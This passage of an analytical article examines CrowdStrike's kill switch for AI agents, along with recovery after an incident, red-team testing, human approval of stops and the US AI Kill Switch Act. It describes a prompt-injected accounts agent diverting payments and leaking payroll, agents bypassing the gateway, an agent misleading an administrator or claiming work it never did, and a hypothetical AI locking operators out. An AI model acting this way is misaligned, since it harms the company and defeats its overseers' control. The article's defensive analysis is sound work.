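Kaushik's second condition concerns which environments the switch covers. Suppose ten copies of the accounts agent read the same doctored invoice, and three of them connect directly to the model provider. The block at 10:10 stops the other seven. The three continue at 15 actions a minute each, or 45 in total, until somebody finds them. This is worse than an ordinary delay because the administrator may believe the incident is over.

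CrowdStrike may eventually narrow this gap. On 23 November it agreed to buy Zscaler in an all-stock deal worth about $43.9 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). Chief executive George Kurtz said the purchase would "add the network" to CrowdStrike's products, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Zscaler inspects companies' internet traffic by routing it through its own servers, and such a service could catch agents that skip the gateway. But the deal still needs regulators' approval, and CrowdStrike would then have to connect the two companies' products.

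The third condition is whether an attacker has compromised the agent or the security infrastructure. Kurtz wrote on X that the switch sits outside the model, where an agent "can't argue with it, rewrite it, or wait it out" (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). The first of these is a real advantage, because the gateway applies its rule whatever text the model produces, even when the agent has been hijacked.

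The rest of the claim is too strong. A harness that keeps retrying does wait out the block, because the harness resumes when somebody lifts it. A model can't argue with a gateway, but it can mislead the person who controls the gateway. The accounts agent might have written in its last message that a manager approved the new bank details, and an administrator in a hurry might believe it. An attacker who has stolen an administrator's login could remove the block without persuading anyone.

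### The work after a stop

The accounts team should call the bank first, because every minute of delay reduces the chance of cancelling a payment. Meanwhile, the security team can start on the rest of the recovery.

**Preserving the records.** The investigators need the conversation, the doctored invoice, the commands the agent ran and the accounting system's history of changes. The November switch helps a little because it leaves the agent's program open, so the team can save a copy of the conversation before closing it. Ending the process by force could lose whatever the harness hadn't written to disk. Stopping a temporary container is riskier still, because its files often disappear.

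The team has to clear the conversation before the agent runs again, so it should keep the copy somewhere that no working agent reads. AI agents helping with the investigation shouldn't read it either, because they could follow the same hidden instruction. CrowdStrike now offers to have its own security agents investigate rogue agents. It says Guardian's guardrails catch unauthorised tool calls by the security agents, which is a sensible precaution when the evidence contains an attack.

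The team should change every credential the agent could have read, since an attacker may have copies of keys the agent never used. Changing a password doesn't always end sessions that are already open, so the team has to close those separately. It should do all this from a computer the agent hasn't used, in case the agent left something behind that can read the new passwords.

Short-lived credentials make this step much smaller. If all the agent's credentials expire in 15 minutes, most will have expired before the team finishes listing them.

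Reversing the agent's 40 changes individually takes longer than restoring the whole accounting system from the previous night's backup, but it leaves everyone else's work alone. For example, if a clerk entered a supplier's genuine new account number at 9:30, restoring the backup would bring back the old number, and the supplier's next payment would go to a closed account. If the agent changed the same record twice, the team should reverse the later change first.

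To do this, the team has to know which changes the agent made. If the agent used an employee's login, the accounting system may list its 40 changes and her own under the same name. CrowdStrike advertises "attribution for every action" as a feature of Agentic IdP, its identity service for agents. With that attribution, the team might not have to rely on the employee's memory of which changes she made.

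An agent would make the corrections faster, but somebody should check each one, because CrowdStrike warns that agents sometimes claim work they never completed. The check should also use information from outside the accounting system. A clerk who rings a supplier to confirm its bank details, for example, should take the number from an old contract, because the stopped agent could have changed the phone numbers too.

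**Notifying those affected.** The company needs to send a correction to the 12 suppliers who received false emails, and it may need to notify the other suppliers whose details the agent read. If the agent exposed personal data, the law may set a deadline for reporting it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Stopping the agent doesn't pause the deadline, so the company needs to work out quickly whose data left its systems. For the payroll archive, that could be every employee.

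To decide whether the agent may run again, the team should first be able to explain what went wrong and what has changed since. It can then replay the attack by giving the agent the doctored invoice in a test system with invented suppliers.

One successful replay isn't enough, because the same agent can respond differently to the same text. If it still follows the hidden instruction one time in ten, the chance that it passes 20 independent tests is

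$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

A team that stopped after 20 clean runs would therefore approve such an agent about one time in eight. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Even then, the team has tested only one invoice, and an attacker can word the next one differently.

CrowdStrike follows a similar procedure in Agentic Adversary Emulation, a service that attacks a customer's systems (with permission) to find routes to its important assets. According to Alspach, AJ Shipley told reporters that after CrowdStrike proposes fixes, its attacking model, Red Tempest, runs again to check that they worked. The service was in early access in November. It tests a company's defences as a whole, so a customer would still need its own tests of the agent it wants to restart.

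### What Fiddler and Dreadnode would add

On the day it launched the switch, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, whose products could help with this work. CrowdStrike didn't disclose the prices, but Otto reported that The Wall Street Journal put them at about $400 million for Fiddler AI and $95 million for Dreadnode.

Fiddler's software traces an agent's decisions and keeps records that auditors can use. It also flags made-up answers and changes in the agent's behaviour over time. When it announced the purchase, CrowdStrike (2026) promised that customers would be able to see what an agent did, understand why, and "prove it stayed within its task".

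Fiddler would be most useful when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. If the accounts agent had changed the 40 bank details because it misread a memo about a bank merger, a trace of its intermediate decisions might show the misreading. The team could then look for other agents that had read the same memo.

Such a trace can give a plausible but wrong account of the mistake, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what produced its action. The promised proof also depends on the customer having written down the task.

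It is also unclear how many agents Fiddler can trace. Otto reports that Fiddler works with LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK, which developers use to build their own agents. In the announcement that Slashdot quotes, CrowdStrike also promises to track third-party and coding agents. To track other companies' agents, it will presumably need those companies' cooperation or the hooks that Guardian already uses.

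Dreadnode tests models and agents before a company deploys them. It attacks them with known methods, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity, and matches them to common security standards. Otto and Alspach both report more than 100 attack methods, while the figure on CrowdStrike's autumn release page is more than 50, possibly because the companies count variants differently. The number matters less than whether the tests resemble the customer's own work. A general prompt injection test might miss an instruction that looks like a routine change of bank details.

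Alspach reports that CrowdStrike also plans to use what Dreadnode learns to improve SafeMind, its family of security models. This could eventually shorten the detection time in the formula.

Dreadnode's tests might have kept the accounts agent out of use until somebody fixed it. They would be less likely to catch an agent that deletes backups because a server is full, since nobody is attacking that agent. Fiddler also evaluates agents before use, checking whether they are accurate, complete tasks and follow policy, which is closer to that problem. CrowdStrike hasn't described either product as a way to reverse an agent's actions, so neither addresses Kaushik's main objection.

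Neither deal appears to have closed by early December. Slashdot wrote in November that CrowdStrike had "acquired" Dreadnode, but a month later CrowdStrike still described both acquisitions as "planned" on its release page. CrowdStrike expects to complete the deals and make both products generally available in the quarter ending on 31 January 2027, which leaves little time between the two steps.

### Evidence from live use

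The launch coverage mentions no customer who has used the switch on a rogue agent, and no test by anyone outside CrowdStrike. Some customers may have used it without saying so, because companies seldom publicise security incidents. There is no public record of how long a stop took, how many agents it missed or what damage remained afterwards. Analysts quoted by CSO Online said the switch looks promising, but only extensive use in live systems will show how effective it is.

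Kurtz said on 23 November that Guardian had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue "in its first year", 24/7 Wall St. reported. That year presumably includes Guardian's predecessor, AIDR, because Guardian was less than three months old. The switch had been available for 20 days. The revenue figure is good evidence that companies want to secure their agents, but it doesn't show whether they use the switch.

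A customer could get better evidence from a drill. The security team would give a harmless agent access to invented supplier records and have it start changing them at a time the staff on duty don't know about. The team would record when the alert arrives, when somebody decides and when the changes stop. The company could then replace the invented numbers in the formula with its own. The team should run at least one drill at night, because a team that takes four minutes to decide at 10:00 on a Tuesday may take until Monday to answer an alert on Saturday.

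## Who decides, and whether the customer stays in control

Whoever answers that Saturday alert also has to decide whether to stop the agent. CrowdStrike leaves this decision to the customer. In the press release that Slashdot quotes, chief executive George Kurtz says the switch "puts power in the hands of the people". CrowdStrike's software detects suspicious activity, an authorised administrator triggers the switch, and a person later restores access. According to the release, an audit trail records every action.

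### The administrator's decision

According to Alspach, AJ Shipley told reporters that the switch was not a "blunt-force instrument" and that administrators have all the context they need to choose between stopping one agent and shutting down all AI. But the November switch blocked whole models or providers, so an administrator worried about one agent had to decide how many others to stop with it.

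CrowdStrike presumably lets each customer choose who is authorised. The choice is hard because the person who sees the alert first often knows the least about the agent. A night-shift analyst can see that the invoice agent has opened the payroll folder, but the finance manager who owns the agent and knows whether there was a reason for that is asleep. Shipley told SiliconANGLE in September that security here is a "shared responsibility", with the customer supplying the context CrowdStrike lacks, but the customer's staff on duty at night may lack that context too.

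A company can settle some of this beforehand. It might let any analyst isolate a single laptop but require a second person's approval to block a whole provider. If nobody answers within five minutes, the analyst could go ahead alone. Otherwise, a rogue agent could keep running all night because the second person didn't answer the phone.

The audit trail helps answer questions afterwards. In Barcelona, Kurtz warned customers that "The model did it" would not satisfy a regulator or a board. Blaming the administrator won't satisfy them either, so a useful record would include the evidence the administrator had at the time, along with the name and the hour. If the trail covers only uses of the switch, it will miss decisions not to use it. For example, if an analyst dismisses the payroll alert at 10:02 and the files are gone by 10:08, the trail will show nothing. A board would most want that dismissal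 explained, so customers should also keep dismissed alerts, with the reasons.

### Kurtz's case for an off switch

Kurtz assumes that companies will deploy agents whatever anyone advises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on safety grounds, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Kurtz objected that the existing risks would remain and that companies running agents would still need protection, according to *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of his CNBC interview. He made the same argument on stage in Barcelona: "Slowing down future AI development won't fix the risks in front of us." He added that models are everywhere, including in attackers' hands.

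Kurtz is right about the existing risks. If every AI company stopped training new models tomorrow, businesses would still have thousands of agents to look after, and nobody could recall the open-weight models already downloaded. But slowing down is meant to limit the risks from future models, and it could do that without fixing today's. A company could reasonably want both slower development and an off switch. The switch also does nothing about the attackers' models he mentions, because it reaches only a customer's own agents.

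Kurtz also argues that an off switch makes deployment safer. He compared it to an airbag, which a car needs even though its makers designed it to drive properly. This seems clearly true for any particular agent, provided the switch can reach it. It's less clear for a company as a whole, because a company that feels safer may deploy more agents or give them more access. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports shutdown legislation, treats this as an advantage. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But if the switch halves the expected loss from each agent and the company then deploys three times as many, its total expected loss rises by half. The extra agents may do enough useful work to justify the greater expected loss.

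Kurtz also has a financial interest in the argument. He called keeping agents safe a huge market opportunity for CrowdStrike, and said that customers had told Anthropic they needed CrowdStrike before they could deploy AI.

Straiker released its Agentic Kill Switch on 5 August, 90 days before CrowdStrike's, and JetStream demonstrated one the same month. Yet by 杨's account, Kurtz said that everybody had been building agents without a button to turn them off, and that now there was one. This was true of CrowdStrike's own products, as Shipley had admitted in September, but not of the whole industry.

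Straiker's switch works with companies' coding agents and with platforms for building agents. Straiker released it alongside tools that find agents and attack them in tests. Mitchell reports that when an agent crosses a defined security boundary, the switch can take it offline and "return control to the security team". The switch seems to stop the agent before consulting anyone, though the description could also fit a design in which a person approves the stop. Straiker's main statistic is that agents exceeded their authority in 85% of successful attack scenarios. This figure excludes failed attacks, so it doesn't measure how often agents resist, and it isn't evidence that the switch works.

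### What the customer controls

"When you deploy agents with a kill switch, you stay in control," Kurtz said in the launch announcement. Control can mean having the authority to stop an agent or being able to stop it in time, and the promise is much stronger on authority than on timing.

The customer's own administrator decides when to cut off an agent and when to let it back in, without asking the model provider. A company that had to open a support request with each provider during an incident would be in a much worse position.

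Having authority over an agent doesn't guarantee that the administrator can stop it in time. The administrator has just as much authority over an unapproved agent on an employee's personal subscription, but the switch can't reach it. In the payroll example, the switch worked within two minutes of the upload starting, but the attacker still got the whole archive. The switch also gives no control over effects already outside the company, such as a completed payment.

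If customers stay in control, people will also blame them when a stop comes too late. In September, when CrowdStrike had no kill switch, SiliconANGLE took Shipley to mean that the customer was accountable "in the meantime". The switch gives customers a better tool, but it doesn't obviously move any of that accountability to CrowdStrike.

### Human approval or an automatic stop

An administrator has to activate CrowdStrike's switch, unlike the circuit breaker in Daniel Bernard's analogy or the airbag in Kurtz's, which act automatically. A breaker trips when the current is too high, and an airbag inflates before the driver can react. The switch resembles a breaker mainly in that a person has to turn things back on.

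Other parts of Guardian act automatically, including the prompt filter, the list of permitted agents and what CrowdStrike calls "automatic containment" of malicious behaviour and compromised assets. People still decide what these parts do, but by setting rules beforehand. This works well for a clear rule, such as which agents may run on finance laptops, but badly for "stop any agent that strays from its task", because the software would have to determine what the task allowed.

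A small calculation helps to show when waiting for a person is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $H$ the extra harm a rogue agent does while it waits for a person's decision, and $C$ the cost of wrongly stopping honest work. If the person would judge correctly, an automatic stop is better when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{or}\quad H > \frac{1-p}{p}\,C.$$

Suppose one alert in a hundred is real, as in the earlier example of a very good detector. Then stopping immediately is worthwhile only if the harm from waiting would be more than 99 times the cost of a wrongful stop. If wrongly stopping one agent wastes $50 of work, the threshold is $4,950, which a payroll leak would easily exceed. If the stop blocks a provider that 250 agents depend on, a mistake costs $12,500 and the threshold rises to about $1.24 million. Few incidents do that much extra damage in the ten minutes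 before somebody answers.

These prices are invented, but they are a good argument for CrowdStrike's decision to require a person for the November switch, largely because the switch is so coarse. Automation would be far easier to justify for a switch that stopped one agent at a time, or for one triggered by better evidence. If half of all alerts were real, the thresholds would fall to $50 and $12,500.

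A sensible compromise is to let software take small, reversible steps immediately and leave large ones to people. For example, the software could cut one laptop off from the internet for ten minutes and call an analyst, who then decides whether to extend the cut or end it. In the payroll example, this might have stopped the upload within seconds of the alert. If the alert had been false, the employee would have lost internet access for ten minutes.

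Ten minutes can do harm in some settings. In one of Straiker's simulated tests, attackers persuaded a medical agent to ignore ventilator readings, and the simulated patient died. A hospital would want to stop that agent at once, but an unnecessary stop could be just as deadly if nothing else is monitoring the ventilator. The hospital needs a separate alarm or a nurse in place before it can safely use a kill switch on the agent, whether a person or a program triggers it.

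Automatic stopping also gives outsiders a way to stop a company's agents. An attacker could send the accounts department 500 invoices, each containing a blatant malicious instruction. The agents might ignore every one, but a detector that stopped any agent that read such text would still shut down the department's work. If a person has to approve each stop, the attacker has to fool that person too. Sending hundreds of alerts their way may be enough, since someone facing that many will start approving stops without reading the alerts.

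A company can also pay CrowdStrike's own analysts to watch its agents around the clock, through a service called Falcon Complete for Falcon Guardian. CrowdStrike promises that they will stop attacks in real time. This could remove the overnight delay, which is often the longest one. But then the person deciding works for CrowdStrike and, by Shipley's own argument, knows less than the customer about which systems are critical. CrowdStrike announced the service two months before the switch, so a customer should ask whether the analysts may use the switch and what they may block without calling the customer first.

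### An attacker with the administrator's account

An attacker who steals an administrator's login can easily use the kill switch to cause an outage, without malicious software or any knowledge of how the agents work. Blocking every provider at the gateway stops every agent in the company, including those that process orders, answer customers and check invoices. An administrator who has just been fired could do the same.

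The attacker might do this to demand money. It could also be the first step of a larger break-in, because blocking the provider behind the security team's own AI tools would slow the team's response to the rest of the attack.

The usual protections for powerful accounts apply here. The company can limit the number of administrators, require a physical security key to log in, and alert several people whenever anyone uses the switch. Requiring two people to approve a company-wide stop is a good defence against a single stolen login, but it slows the response in a real emergency, so it makes most sense for the broadest blocks. The company also needs a separate emergency account for undoing a malicious block.

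The audit trail offers limited protection. It may deter employees, who know it will record their names. But if an attacker has stolen an employee's login, it will record that employee's name instead of the attacker's, and an attacker with enough access might try to delete the records. Copying them to a system that the same administrators can't change would protect them from deletion.

### Dependence on CrowdStrike, and the July 2024 outage

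NAND Research expects Guardian to become the default way for companies that already use Falcon to secure agents. This is convenient, but it also concentrates many functions in one supplier. CrowdStrike would find the agents, judge their behaviour, carry the traffic that the switch blocks and keep the record of who used the switch. A customer that adopts Agentic IdP would also get the agents' credentials from CrowdStrike. One serious fault could affect several of these functions at once.

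At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Falcon sensors on Windows. The file, meant to help the sensor recognise an attack technique, required 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

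Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed at every restart before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by going to each machine. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to be back online.

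CrowdStrike then changed how it tests and releases these files. It added checks that the number of inputs matches and that the sensor can't read past the end of them. It began sending files to small groups of devices first and watching for crashes before releasing them more widely. It also gave customers more control over when their devices receive the files, and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. These were the right changes, though gradual release was already common elsewhere in the industry.

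Gradual release partly defeats the purpose of a kill switch, which is supposed to act everywhere at once. Suppose the planned version of the switch ends an agent on 5,000 laptops by looking for a digital signature, and the company's code editor has the same signature. An instant order would close the editor on every laptop. If the switch instead acted on ten laptops first and waited a minute, someone could notice the mistake. In a real attack, that minute would give each remaining copy of the agent time for about 15 more actions, at one every four seconds. That delay seems acceptable for most incidents, and an administrator could have the option to skip it.

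The November switch is safer in this respect than the one CrowdStrike plans. It acts at the gateway, so a mistaken block stops agents but leaves the laptops working. The administrator can reverse the block without touching the laptops, whereas in 2024 the correction couldn't reach the machines that needed it most.

### A customer's switch and a developer's

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can also stop agents by suspending an account or withdrawing a model from everyone. They can do this whether or not a request came through a customer's gateway, so they could stop the employee's agent on a personal subscription or an attacker's agent running outside the company, neither of which CrowdStrike's switch can reach.

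However, developers know much less about what an agent is allowed to do. A developer may be able to read an agent's request to open the payroll folder, but it can't tell whether the employee using the agent works in payroll. If a company's 250 agents share one account, suspending the account stops all of them, which is as coarse as CrowdStrike's block. Neither kind of switch stops an open-weight model somebody has downloaded onto their own computer.

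Customers also can't control when a developer's switch is used. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a temporary worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. A bank with agents built on those models would have lost them even if every agent had behaved perfectly. Its own kill switch wouldn't have helped, because it can only stop agents. Automatic failover to a second provider would have helped, although failover can also bypass a block at the gateway.

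### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill on 23 July that would require AI developers to have kill switches and let the government order their use. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached another company's systems during an internal test.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at normal cloud prices. It applies only if the company offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so only a handful of companies would qualify. A business that just uses agents for its own invoices would not, so the bill wouldn't require CrowdStrike's customers to have a kill switch.

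Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use. They would report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Covered incidents include:

- interference by an AI system with a lawful order to shut it down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
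- concealment by a system of what it can do, or is doing, from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The developer would have to preserve the model and its records, and notify users where practicable. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

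A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first review ended. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives the developer's customers no such right, although they might lose more from the shutdown than the developer.

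TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem of business continuity. The bill partly addresses it by requiring the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving essential operations to an earlier version, though it would not have to adopt any of them.

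Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill is fairly specific on the first two points but weak on the third, because it defines "loss of control" so broadly. Read literally, that definition could include the invoice agent, since nobody at the company intended it to upload the payroll folder. The department would presumably ignore such a small case, and its response would have to be proportionate, but a power this serious shouldn't rely on officials choosing not to use it.

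Other critics doubt that a shutdown would work. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. The article concludes that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". Such an AI would defeat a switch that depended on those passwords, which is a reason to build the switch where the AI can't reach it. CrowdStrike's gateway does this, and it is the gateway's best feature. A more serious objection is that shutdowns are too complicated across many data centres. The bill addresses this only by telling developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down.

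The bill also fits its sponsors' own examples poorly. Congressman Ted Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the OpenAI incident and the June order against Anthropic's models. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents have to happen outside structured testing, while the OpenAI breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended once another company's systems were involved. In Anthropic's case, the sponsors were concerned about how good the models were at hacking. A dangerous ability isn't a covered incident by itself, so the emergency power might not have applied there either. The draft on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain part of the mismatch.

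In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill expires and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They might then have a better chance, because in January Democrats take control of the House and Lieu becomes their caucus chair, a post House Democrats elected him to on 18 November.
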